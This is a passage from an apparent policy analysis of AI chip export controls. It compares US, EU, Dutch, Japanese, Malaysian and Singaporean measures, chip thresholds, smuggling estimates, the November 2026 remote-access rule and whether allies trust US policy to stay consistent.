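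The Dutch and Japanese governments turned out to have broader powers than expected. CSIS found that the Dutch relied on Article 9 of the EU's dual-use regulation, which lets a member state control unlisted goods for reasons of public security or human rights. Japan used its 1949 foreign exchange and trade law. Neither government needed its parliament to pass a new statute, which helps explain why each could turn the January understanding into law within about seven months. By May 2026, 19 of the 27 EU countries had used Article 9 for goods of some kind, according to a table in the Official Journal of the European Union.

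Allies have been much slower to adopt controls for which they have no ready legal power. CSIS compared the American tools with those of the EU, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan:

| American tool | What allies have |
|---|---|
| Control list | National lists that can go beyond the multilateral regimes |
| List of restricted companies | Narrower lists in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan; none in the EU |
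| Controls on goods for a particular use, such as making advanced chips | Mostly limited to weapons of mass destruction and military uses |
| Controls on what citizens and companies do abroad | For the most part, no equivalent |
| Foreign direct product rule | No meaningful equivalent |

Only the first row lets most allies copy an American chip control directly. A three-country deal can therefore change control lists quickly but leave the rest of the American system unmatched for years, regardless of what diplomats agree.

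Allied lists also tend not to single out a country. National lists in the EU apply to exports to every destination outside the Union unless an entry states otherwise (Lester, 2026, *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists*). The Dutch can therefore list a machine without naming China, then refuse licences for Chinese buyers case by case. This makes the list easier to adopt, but it leaves the important decision to licensing officials, and outsiders rarely see what they decide.

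### Wassenaar and the matching national lists

The multilateral route is slow even when no member obstructs it. Governments can usually add items to the Wassenaar list only once a year, and CSIS estimates that an addition can take up to three years under favourable conditions. Russia has consistently vetoed additions since it invaded Ukraine in 2022, according to the law firm Akin's *EU Updates Dual-Use Export Control List* (2025). A 2024 European Commission White Paper is more cautious, referring to reports that Russia had blocked controls on emerging technologies.

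The arrangement still partly works. National Law Review (2026) describes the changes that the multilateral regimes agreed before the EU's latest update, many of which relax controls. One common type of industrial laser now needs a licence only above 2 kilowatts, up from 1, and rechargeable battery cells need one only above 500 watt-hours per kilogram, up from 350. Lasers and batteries are Wassenaar items, so Russia must have accepted these changes.

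The clearest examples of tightening came from the Australia Group, which controls goods useful for chemical and biological weapons. It now covers machines that can build DNA or RNA chains longer than 500 bases, down from 1,500. The group also has more than 40 members and decides by consensus, but Russia is not a member. This suggests that a large consensus body can still add controls if its members broadly agree about the threat. The example somewhat overstates the case for using multilateral bodies to control chips, because controls on DNA machines reduce trade much less than chip controls do.

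Governments that supported the blocked controls began to adopt them nationally, an approach known as "Wassenaar minus one". Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* names France, the Netherlands, Spain, Italy, Germany, Finland and Sweden as EU countries with national lists of such controls, and warns that the lists may differ in wording, legal form and coverage.

One such difference arose in 2024, when an entry in Britain's *Amendments to the Export Control Order 2008* set a data transfer rate of 600 gigabytes per second as a test for chips, though the United States had dropped that test in October 2023.

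Finland's national list took effect on 15 September 2024. It included chips with a TPP (a measure of computing power) of 6,000 or more, according to an unofficial translation in Aalto University's *National Control List* (2024). The EU adopted the same figure 14 months later.

Finland also received the quickest reward of any country discussed here. The Bureau of Industry and Security added it to the new licence exception for countries with equivalent controls on 17 September 2024, two days after the Finnish law took effect, according to *United States liberalises export of high technology products to Finland*, from Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs. The ministry said its national list would help Finland obtain advanced technology from other countries, so the prospect of easier imports was evidently part of the appeal. That prospect cannot explain every national list, however, because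 the Dutch controls predate the exception by a year.

On 2 December 2024, the bureau extended its controls over foreign-made chipmaking equipment but exempted equipment exported from more than 30 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands but not South Korea or Taiwan. Dutch and Japanese firms therefore did not need an American licence in addition to their own government's. The exemption was a less targeted reward than the September exception, since it also covered European countries with hardly any chipmaking equipment to control.

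Matching lists have spread beyond the old allies too. Malaysia's trade ministry, MITI (2025), issued a directive on AI chips in July 2025, three months before Malaysia promised in its trade agreement to align with American controls. The version updated that December has a lower tier with the same TPP and density limits as the American entry, and its number, 3U090, resembles the American 3A090. Because the directive came before the promise, it is harder to credit the trade agreement with the change.

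### The EU's way round the veto

Because seven EU members had their own national lists, exporters faced seven sets of rules within a single market. EU law offers a partial remedy. Once the Commission publishes a country's national list, other members may require licences for the same items, but they do not have to. According to Lester, the Commission's July 2026 edition contained lists from Spain, the Netherlands and Finland.

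A change to the EU's common list binds all 27 countries at once. The Commission makes such changes through delegated acts, which become law unless the Council or the European Parliament objects within two months, or four if either asks for more time. No single government has a veto at that stage. But the Commission may amend the list only "in conformity with the relevant obligations and commitments" that member states have accepted in the multilateral regimes or through treaties. So when Russia blocked a control at Wassenaar, that control also stayed off the EU's list.

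In its White Paper of 24 January 2024, the Commission proposed that if member states confirmed that they had committed to controlling the blocked items, it could treat that commitment as the legal basis for a delegated act. On 23 May 2025 the member states told the Commission that they had all made the commitment, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement", although the Arrangement itself had not agreed to control the items. A lawyer could argue that a promise among some members of a regime is not a commitment under it, but neither the Council nor Parliament stopped the act.

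The Commission adopted the regulation on 8 September 2025, and it took effect on 15 November. The new entries are numbered in the 500s, which distinguishes them from those agreed in the regimes. This "500 series" covers quantum computers, several kinds of chipmaking equipment and, in entry 3A501, chips with a TPP of 6,000 or more. Britain prepared similar regulations, due to take effect on 16 December 2025 according to Mondaq's *European Commission Revises Dual-Use List*.

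The second round followed the same steps. Member states reported further commitments on 15 April 2026, the Commission adopted Regulation 2026/2288 on 14 September, and it took effect on 20 November. The regulation added less powerful but dense data-centre chips, and equipment for cleaning wafers, depositing the metals molybdenum and ruthenium, and inspecting the masks used in extreme ultraviolet lithography. According to Mondaq's *EU Tightens Controls On Emerging Technologies* (2026), Norway, which is outside the EU but keeps its list in line with the EU's, was expected to make the same changes.

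Common entries may also protect individual governments. Kilcrease advised early on that the whole EU should back any Dutch controls, because China would find it harder to retaliate against a large coalition. Holland High Tech's *EU takes over export control of dual-use technologies to bypass Russian blockade* makes a similar point about American pressure, which the Netherlands had faced alone over ASML. But in July 2026 the Netherlands still had a national list for lithography and other chipmaking equipment, so Dutch ministers still had to answer for some of the most contested controls themselves.

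The list's effects also depend on the destination. EU sanctions ban the sale of any listed dual-use item to Russia, with some exceptions, so the ban automatically covered the new entries. Exports of these items to China instead require a licence, which national authorities may grant. Exporters can send many listed goods to nine partners, including the United States, Japan and Britain, under a standing EU authorisation.

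### One chip under two lists

The American and European lists now use the same two measures, but with different limits:

| Test | United States, since 2023 | EU, from November 2025 | EU, since 20 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP alone | 4,800 or more | 6,000 or more | 6,000 or more |
| TPP with high density | 1,600 or more, density 5.92 or more | None | 1,600 to below 6,000, density 5.92 or more |
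| Lower tier for less dense chips | Yes | None | None |
| Chips not meant for data centres | Exempt below 4,800 | No exemption | Exempt below 6,000 |

NVIDIA's L40S, a data-centre chip that the company announced in August 2023, shows what the differences mean. Its data sheet gives a dense speed of 733 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, and its die measures about 609 square millimetres. So:

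TPP = 733 × 8 = 5,864

Performance density = 5,864 ÷ 609 ≈ 9.6

The first American rule would not have covered the L40S, which lacks the fast links that the rule tested for. The 2023 rule covers it because its TPP of 5,864 is above 4,800. The EU's 2025 entry did not cover it because its TPP was 136 points, or about 2 per cent, too low. The 2026 entry does, because its TPP is between 1,600 and 6,000, its density is well above 5.92 and NVIDIA designed it for data centres.

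The last condition leaves out some chips that the United States controls. NVIDIA's RTX 4090 gaming card uses the same type of die as the L40S and has a TPP of about 5,285. The American exemption for chips not meant for data centres ends at 4,800, so the card is on the American list. It is not on the European list because its TPP is below 6,000 and NVIDIA designed it for gaming.

| Chip | TPP | Density | American list | EU list, 2025 | EU list, 2026 |
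|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| L40S | 5,864 | 9.6 | Yes | No | Yes |
| RTX 4090 | 5,285 | 8.7 | Yes | No | No |
| Hypothetical data-centre chip | 3,000 | 4.0 | Yes, lower tier | No | No |

Under these thresholds, the American list covers every chip on the European list and some others. A trader looking for the looser rule would therefore look to Europe. For NVIDIA's chips, the opportunity is smaller than the table suggests, because American rules on reexports and foreign-made goods still apply to them abroad. The European entries matter more for chips outside those rules. They also give European customs officers their own law to enforce.

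The EU's drafters evidently worked from the American text. In a note to the 2025 entry, the European Commission illustrates the threshold of 6,000 with a chip that performs 750 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits. The first figure is correct, since 750 × 8 = 6,000, but 300 × 16 = 4,800, which is the American threshold. The second figure should be 375 trillion. The error probably has little practical effect.

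### Agreement took longer than lawmaking

For each of these changes, governments first reached a political agreement and then turned it into law. The table measures both stages in months from the American announcement that the change followed. For the Netherlands and Japan, the agreement is the understanding of January 2023. For the EU, it is the member states' notice to the Commission that they had accepted new commitments.

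| Change | Months to agreement | Months from agreement to legal force | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, chipmaking equipment | 3.7 | 5.8 | 9.5 |
| Netherlands, chipmaking equipment | 3.7 | 7.1 | 10.8 |
| EU, chips with a TPP of 6,000 or more | 31.5 | 5.8 | 37.3 |
| EU, dense data-centre chips | 29.9 | 7.2 | 37.1 |
| Wassenaar, equivalent chip controls | No agreement by November 2026 | | |

In total, the EU took more than three times as long as the Netherlands or Japan to change its control list, and about as long as CSIS estimates for a slow addition to the Wassenaar list. But nearly all of the extra time came before the political agreement. Once all 27 governments had made their commitments, the EU changed its list about as fast as one country acting alone, so EU procedure did not cause the delay.

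Three governments surely agreed faster than 27 partly because there were fewer of them, but the two cases also differ in other ways. Washington pressed the Dutch and Japanese hard because their firms made tools that China could not get elsewhere. EU firms make few chips that could replace NVIDIA's, so European governments had less reason to hurry and Washington had less reason to push them. European governments also spent part of the time creating a legal route that did not exist in 2022. The second round could use that route from the start and still took 37 months, although it began before the first round had finished.

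The EU also still updates its list annually. In both years, member states made their commitments in spring and the new list took effect in November. If they keep to that pattern, a new kind of chip that appears in June will not come under EU control for about 17 months, even if nobody objects. That is longer than the usual gap between new AI chips, which come out about once a year. The Dutch can add controls to a national list between EU updates, but they would again be acting alone.

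The 2023 equipment controls were a plurilateral success, achieved by three governments outside any institution. The matching national lists were also plurilateral, although each government acted under its own law and the United States rewarded some of them separately. The EU's chip entries are harder to classify as bilateral, plurilateral or multilateral. The EU, a standing institution, made them binding on all its members, which is the strongest form of alignment among these cases. But it first needed every member's consent, and it took the main definitions from a list that the United States had written alone.

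Wassenaar helped governments introduce controls that it never adopted itself. Its members shared a numbering system, technical definitions and a habit of updating their lists together, and the EU used membership of the arrangement as the legal basis for going beyond it. Governments without that history would have had to build all of this first. They therefore have reason to keep Wassenaar while working around it, and to doubt that a new group could match the EU's pace immediately.

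American policy kept changing in the meantime. The EU's new entry caught up with the US density test of 2023, but a US rule on data centres with Chinese customers took effect one day before the entry did. The EU list covers goods that need a licence to leave Europe, so it does not apply when a Chinese customer remotely uses a chip in Malaysia.

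## Whether aligned rules keep chips from excluded buyers

Chips can reach excluded buyers even when governments adopt the same control list. Traders can ship chips to China through a third country, in breach of American law. Chinese companies can also rent computing power from data centres abroad without importing chips, which was usually legal until November 2026. They have good reason to try both, because Chinese chipmakers cannot yet meet their needs. According to *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as NVIDIA in 2026.

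### How many chips reach China

The most detailed public estimate of diversion is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). It measures chips in H100-equivalents, so a chip with twice the H100's peak speed at 8 bits counts as two. Epoch estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure would be about a third of China's computing power and 3 per cent of the world's.

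Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so Epoch estimated the total in two ways. One starts from the export side. Indictments and news reports allege the diversion or disappearance of chips worth about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch reduced that number, because some allegations may be wrong and some chips may never have reached China, and then scaled it up for smuggling that nobody has noticed. A simplified version shows how much depends on the last step. Suppose that half of the alleged total, or 141,000, really reached China:

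| Share of smuggling that investigators detect | Implied total, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,410,000 |
| 25% | 564,000 |
| 80% | 176,000 |

Epoch's own export-side estimate is close to this, at 530,000 with a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Its central detection rate of about 25 per cent comes partly from research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. The analogy is reasonable, but nobody has measured the rate for chips.

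The other estimate starts from the resale market inside China, where selling the chips is legal. Epoch estimated that there were 38 to 150 vendors in 2024 and that each sold roughly 200 to 12,000 chips per year. It multiplied these figures and added an allowance for buyers who bypass vendors. The result was 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

The two results overlap, which is somewhat reassuring, although a few cases appear in the evidence for both. *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, put the 2024 total at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips, a range that includes Epoch's figure of 169,000 for that year. This agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because Epoch borrowed much of its resale model from the CNAS researchers. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, whose estimate was 452,000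 H100-equivalents, also started from their work.

The research firm SemiAnalysis believes that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted NVIDIA hardware has reached China. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs* converts this to as many as 1.5 million of NVIDIA's B200 chips, assuming 1,000 watts each. That many B200s would equal more than 3 million H100-equivalents, about twice the top of Epoch's range. The conversion is doubtful, however, because SemiAnalysis did not say how many chips it had counted, and its figure would represent fewer chips if it includes power for cooling and networking.

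Documented cases are far smaller than any of these totals. Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China* warns against mixing up court files, trade records and models. In the largest American case, prosecutors allege that an intermediary bought about $2.5 billion of servers, but they specify only about $510 million in shipments to China. C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, traced 50 diverted shipments, worth a total of $13.4 million, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. C4ADS (2026) says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume.

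Smuggling seems to have grown while more governments were adopting chip controls. Epoch's central estimate of smuggled computing power rose from 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025, as Britain, Finland, Malaysia and the EU put AI chips on control lists. This doesn't show that the lists failed. The United States also restricted NVIDIA's popular H20 chip in April 2025, which gave buyers a new reason to smuggle. Much of the growth came from newer, faster chips, since the number of smuggled chips rose only from 169,000 to 280,000. The EU's entry applied for only the last six weeks of 2025.

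The controls probably keep many chips out of China. Epoch AI estimates that 72 per cent of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including what China makes itself. Even without controls, American companies would have bought more than Chinese ones, so the gap overstates the controls' effect. But smuggling on the scale Epoch describes has fallen far short of closing the gap.

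### Renting chips abroad

None of Epoch's smuggling figures includes chips that Chinese customers use in other countries. The investor Stephen Wu said in The Korea Times' *How China gets the Nvidia chips it needs to develop AI* (2026) that "US export controls restrict where a chip is shipped, not who uses it". A company in Shenzhen, for example, can send its data to a data centre in Malaysia and use the chips there.

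For years, the Bureau of Industry and Security held that providing computing capacity was not subject to its regulations, because the provider sends the customer no commodity, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes this earlier guidance. Malaysia could therefore have copied the American control list word for word, and inspected every shipment, without affecting data centres that rent out capacity. Better enforcement against smuggling might even have helped them, by sending them the smugglers' customers.

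Several Chinese developers reportedly rented chips in this way. Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser, said in summer 2026 that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had used high-end NVIDIA chips in Thailand. Fortune (2025) reported that in June 2025 Malaysia was checking a Wall Street Journal story that Chinese engineers had brought data into the country to build AI models there.

The total computing power available to China is unknown. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates it at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including rented chips, and names remote access and smuggling as the two biggest sources of uncertainty. Malaysia alone imported an estimated 275,000 NVIDIA AI chips in 2024 and 2025, according to Fernholz's *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China's most powerful AI models*, but many of them serve American companies.

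Evidence from a model cannot show whether the chips used to train it were in China or offshore. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, examined the published weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of leading Chinese models. He found signs that developers had trained them on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, which the United States bans from export to China. Fernholz points out that the chips could have been in an offshore data centre, so the developers may not have broken the law.

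### The American rule of November 2026

The United States tried to close both routes with one rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The bureau released the rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later.

The rule relies on licensing to prevent smuggling, requiring licences for transfers to and within Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. The bureau says these five countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", and the Commerce Secretary can add others. Officials decide applications case by case. They consider how effective the country's export controls are and how well it works with the bureau on enforcement, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A government that improves its inspections might therefore help its companies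 get chips, although the rule doesn't guarantee this.

Recipients whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in the United States are exempt from the licence requirement. Their suppliers instead send the bureau monthly reports that name the parties, destination, product and quantity. An American cloud company can therefore fill a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one. The exemption can be justified on enforcement grounds, because American regulators can question an American parent company more easily than a foreign one, but it also gives American firms a commercial advantage in countries that had no say in the rule.

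Against remote access, the rule applies its limit of 12 million TPP to data centres worldwide that serve companies headquartered in China, Macau or another embargoed country. The limit is roughly a thousandth of the smuggled total that Epoch estimates, and exporters need a licence if they know that a data centre will exceed it. It covers:

- linked data centres, which count as one if they pool their resources
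- indirect access, for example through a customer elsewhere that trains models for a Chinese company
- data centres that American companies run abroad
- chips already installed, if the operator later takes on a Chinese customer above the limit

If a data centre refuses to say who its customers are, the bureau will presume that its supplier knew of a forbidden use. Computing power used only to recommend products and content, as an online shop does, is exempt if the exporter reports it.

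Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. After that they face "future export restrictions". The transition applies to operators that supply a "significant volume" of computing power. The rule doesn't define that term, but according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), it is reasonable to expect it to include anything above 12 million TPP.

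The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. The bureau had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have given it power over cloud services, but Congress has not passed it, so WilmerHale questions whether the bureau has authority for every part of the rule. A court could accept the limits on shipping chips but reject the attempt to regulate a Malaysian company that rents out chips it already owns.

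The United States unilaterally imposed the rule on countries that had recently agreed to work with Washington. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) is dated 15 November, the day Singapore, a founding member of Pax Silica, signed the San Francisco Declaration. A year earlier, Malaysia had promised in its trade agreement to align with American export controls. Israel also signed the declaration. Holland & Knight expects a separate part of the rule to disrupt Israeli chip designers immediately unless the bureau has already approved them.

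Under the rule, the bureau will also watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the American system. Washington chose to act without its partners' consent, but it still needs their help because American officials cannot enter a foreign data centre without permission.

### How Singapore and Malaysia responded

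Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said on 17 November that Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, though it would act against businesses that use Singapore to get round them or that break Singaporean law. He also said the government knew how data centres in Singapore were using their chips and could arrange for US authorities to check, according to Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*.

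Wong had to explain why Singapore accounted for 22 per cent of NVIDIA's revenue from chip sales, in figures from 2025, when only 1 per cent of the chips are used there. If both are shares of NVIDIA's worldwide sales, about 21 of every 22 chips billed to Singapore are used elsewhere.

This gap is not by itself evidence of smuggling, because many international companies buy through an office in Singapore and have the goods delivered to another country. Wong said the vast majority of the chips never enter Singapore. Inspecting cargo there would therefore achieve little. Singapore can investigate the company that placed the order and demand its records, but only customs officers in the country of delivery can see the chips arrive.

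Malaysia has the opposite problem, because chips do arrive there in large numbers. Fortune (2025) reported in March that Washington had asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of NVIDIA chips. After the November rule, trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani said that data centres should comply and that the government would inform all 117 approved projects once it understood the requirements. Data centres will also have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls* reported that Washington had separately blacklisted several companies in the region and that Malaysia promised to tell operators not to host or serve them.

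In the same report, the bank CIMB estimated that a six-month disruption to data centres, with a quarter of construction postponed, could cut Malaysia's economic growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points.

Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim set a limit to this cooperation on 1 December. According to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026), he accepted that American companies making chips in Malaysia might have to export them only to the United States. He refused any condition that stopped Chinese or other foreign companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets. His remarks concerned investment and manufacturing, whereas the American rule concerns data centres and their customers, so he could hold to his position without openly defying the rule. But that position gives Washington little reason to expect Malaysia to help turn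 away Chinese customers.

Malaysia's formal commitments are much closer to US policy than Singapore's. Malaysia has an AI chip directive with American thresholds and has promised in writing to match US controls, while Singapore's prime minister rejects any duty to enforce them. But Singapore has the clearer record of letting American officials in, which may matter more to where chips go. The November rule put both countries under the same licence requirement, so any advantage for Singapore will have to come later, from how officials decide individual applications.

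### The Megaspeed case

The case of Megaspeed, a data-centre company based in Singapore, tests what bilateral inspection can find. C4ADS cites press reports that Megaspeed was the largest importer of NVIDIA hardware in Southeast Asia, with $4.6 billion of imports from 2022 to 2025. Singapore's police and customs service began investigating it and several other companies in February 2025 over possible false declarations about server purchases. In June 2025, Singapore let US officials carry out an on-site check there.

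The check did not settle the matter. Bloomberg later reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA processors by November 2025, but that NVIDIA had catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Megaspeed denies the allegations. Epoch AI says it is possible that none of the other roughly 50,000 went to China. As of November 2026, the United States was investigating the company and Malaysia was investigating its local unit.

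Finding a shortage of that size should not be difficult. Suppose an inspector has the serial numbers of all 136,000 processors, picks ten at random and asks to see them. If 50,000 are missing, the chance that all ten are present is about 1 per cent:

(86,000 ÷ 136,000)¹⁰ ≈ 0.01

An inspection works only if the inspector has a complete list of serial numbers, which the seller holds, and access to every site where the chips might be. The data centres in question were in Malaysia, so an inspector admitted only by Singapore could not have counted the chips there. The operator must also be unable to substitute other equipment for the chips. In the $2.5 billion case, American prosecutors allege that the defendants deceived auditors about which servers were present. A visit also establishes only where the chips are that day. A company could move them a week later, or keep them all in place and rent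 them to a customer in China.

### What governments could share

Other measures could cover some of what an inspector misses, but each needs the consent of different governments.

| Measure | What it can reveal | Who has to agree |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Whether chips are where their owner says | The host government |
| Reports of chip imports and power use | Chips that a data centre bought but is not running | The host government |
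| Shared customs records | Shipments that one country recorded and another did not | Every government on the route that supplies records |
| Common end-user list | Buyers that another member has already restricted | All members, some of which would need new laws |
| Location checks | Chips that have left their approved area | The United States, for chips under its rules |
| Customer checks | Who rents the chips | The United States can demand them, but host governments can best verify them |

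Malaysia's plan to collect data on electricity use is promising because power use is hard to hide. If 50,000 chips rated at 1,000 watts each left a data centre, its maximum demand would fall by at least 50 megawatts, and the electricity company would probably notice. Malaysia can introduce this measure without a treaty, but its value to other governments would depend on whether Malaysia shared the results.

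Sharing customs records could help officials explain discrepancies that already appear in published trade data. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports. Some of the $3.2 billion difference may be innocent, since countries value goods differently and may classify shipments in transit differently. The published totals also don't name the companies involved. Officials who could compare individual shipments might separate the innocent cases from the suspicious ones within days, while the buyers were still in business.

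Such sharing would also address a complaint from Malaysia. Johari said he had received no evidence of illegal re-exports, and asked for the names of the companies involved and their shipping documents. Washington is about to collect much more of this information through licences and monthly reports, but the rule does not require it to share any. Unlike separate deals with Washington, a multilateral arrangement would let the two governments match Singapore's information on who placed an order with Malaysia's on what arrived, without waiting for a third country to do it. Only the governments on a route would need to take part, so China would have no veto, although it could stop publishing its own import data.

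Governments would find it harder to agree on a common list of restricted buyers, because each name is a judgement about a company that may employ voters in a member country. They can even disagree about basic facts, as when Washington said that three of the companies it had blacklisted were Malaysian and Kuala Lumpur said only two were. Lists of names also miss related companies. A rule the United States adopted in September 2025 would extend its restrictions to any foreign company at least half owned by listed parties, including one in which two such parties held 30 and 20 per cent. But the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) keeps the rule on hold until 10 January 2027. Washington and Beijing have extended their trade truce to the same date, according to The National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026). If partners adopted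 the American list, its reach would therefore depend on negotiations with China, the country it was mainly meant to restrict.

Location checks need the least diplomacy. The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require companies to verify that AI chips stay in authorised places. Because NVIDIA designs the chips in the United States, Congress could make this a condition of sale without asking Singapore or Malaysia. The signal-timing method described earlier would show that a chip had left Malaysia for China, even if the paperwork still listed it in Malaysia. It would not prevent remote access, because a rented chip stays in its authorised location.

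Controls on rented chips depend on knowing who the customer is, and the November rule makes data centres and their suppliers responsible for finding out. ChinaTalk had called for checks of this kind, partly because nobody can judge how well the controls work without them. But a foreign company can hide who owns it, and the best evidence is usually in company registers and bank records that only the host government can compel anyone to produce. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that evasion tends to happen in the gaps between national regimes. If Singapore and Malaysia turn away a Chinese customer, it can look for a data centre in a country with weaker checks, where the American rule can be enforced only as far as the government allows.

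## Whether agreements last and partners trust them

Inspections and customer checks have to continue for years, so a government that pays for them needs some trust in its partners, meaning an expectation that they will keep their own controls even when selling would be profitable. Friendly words at a summit are poor evidence of trust, because a government gives up nothing by saying them. Better evidence is what a partner does when a large customer wants the forbidden product, and how much other governments spend in reliance on its promise.

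Suppose that matching an American control costs a partner 6 at the start, in cancelled orders and new inspectors. It then brings the partner 2 a year in security for as long as Washington keeps its own control. If the chance that Washington drops the control at the end of any year is *r*, the control lasts 1/*r* years on average:

Expected gain = 2/*r* − 6

| Chance that Washington drops the control each year | Average duration | Partner's expected gain |
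|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 years | 14 |
| 25% | 4 years | 2 |
| 33% | 3 years | 0 |
| 50% | 2 years | −2 |

At 50 per cent, the partner would do better to refuse, even if it fully shared Washington's view of the danger.

### A fast deal that has lasted

The 2023 understanding on chipmaking equipment took less than four months to reach, yet the Dutch and Japanese controls have survived for more than three years, through a change of president in Washington and changes of government in The Hague. This is evidence against the common argument that quick deals collapse when leaders change. The same argument holds that institutions endure, though they take years to build, and CoCom supports this because it lasted more than four decades.

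The Netherlands and Japan have also extended their export controls. The Netherlands added measuring and inspection equipment from April 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Netherlands tightens export controls on sanctioned semiconductor equipment*. Japan published a draft list of 21 more items in January 2025, its third expansion in less than two years, according to the trade database Market Access Map.

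Selling the restricted machines to China would have been profitable. China's share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15 per cent in 2022 to 40 per cent in 2024, according to the Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. But the controls were easier to accept because ASML could still sell China many older machines, and the United States backed the controls with threats. Their survival is therefore stronger evidence of Dutch and Japanese reliability than of either government's trust in Washington.

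### The AI Diffusion Rule

The United States, which had asked the others to act, changed course more often than they did. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips that was due to take effect on 15 May. Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) describes the rule's three tiers of countries. A small group of close allies faced almost no restrictions, and countries under a US arms embargo remained cut off. Each country in the large middle tier could import the equivalent of up to 50,000 H100s from 2025 to 2027, or twice that if its government signed an agreement with Washington.

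Large cloud companies with trusted status could build more, but they could place no more than 7 per cent of their AI computing power in any one middle-tier country and no more than 25 per cent in the whole tier.

The rule in effect offered most of the world the same bilateral deal, in which governments that accepted American security conditions could get more chips. Several partners resented their placement, and India and Israel complained. Israel, Poland, Portugal and Switzerland were all in the middle tier, and the rule gave no clear path from there to the top tier.

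Days before the rule was due to take effect, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. The administration formally rescinded the rule only in November 2026, according to Head Topics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations*. For eighteen months, governments knew that the old rule would not be enforced but not what would replace it. Data centres multiplied in countries such as Singapore, where Chinese companies could rent their chips, and then the new rule required licences there.

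| Date | American decision | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Worldwide licence requirement with country tiers | Tighter |
| May 2025 | Decision not to enforce it | Looser |
| December 2025 | Permission to sell H200 chips to China | Looser |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review instead of presumed denial | Looser |
| November 2026 | Licences for five more countries and limits on remote access | Tighter |

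A partner that began negotiating for a higher cap in early 2025 would have wasted its effort, although a new president may replace a predecessor's rule and allies had disliked parts of this one. Samsung and SK hynix of South Korea faced a similar problem. They had standing permission to equip their Chinese factories, but from late 2025 Washington replaced it with one-year approvals, according to Kyunghyang Shinmun's *더 강해진 미 대중 반도체 수출통제 법안*.

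### H200 sales to China

The decision on NVIDIA's H200 went further, because it allowed sales to China, the country the controls were meant to restrict. The H200 has the same processor as the H100, and so the same TPP of 15,832, but more memory. President Trump announced in December 2025 that NVIDIA could sell it to approved Chinese customers, with 25 per cent going to the US government. Reuters' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump’s decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips* called this a marked break with the practice of both the Biden administration and the first Trump administration.

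In November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee released licensing records showing that NVIDIA and AMD had asked to ship 3.4 million H200 and MI325X chips to China. Freedom Bunker's *Revealed* (2026) reports that by 11 May the Bureau of Industry and Security had approved 879,868 of them, about a quarter, across 21 applications. Tencent was cleared to receive 150,000, Alibaba 75,000, Baidu 43,000 and BYD 4,000. The Pentagon lists all four as Chinese military companies, and together they account for 31 per cent of the approved chips.

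The approved total would exceed Epoch AI's central estimate of all the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 (660,000 H100-equivalents), even if each approved chip were only as fast as an H100. But few of the approved chips seem to have arrived. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* reports that none had been delivered by May, that an official described shipments in July as very few, and that NVIDIA has since stopped them. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blaming a "paucity of orders" from China.

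The decision therefore added much less to China's computing power than the licensing figures suggest. But the approvals matter more than the deliveries to a partner judging Washington's commitment, because they show what it was willing to sell.

### What a partner learns from a relaxation

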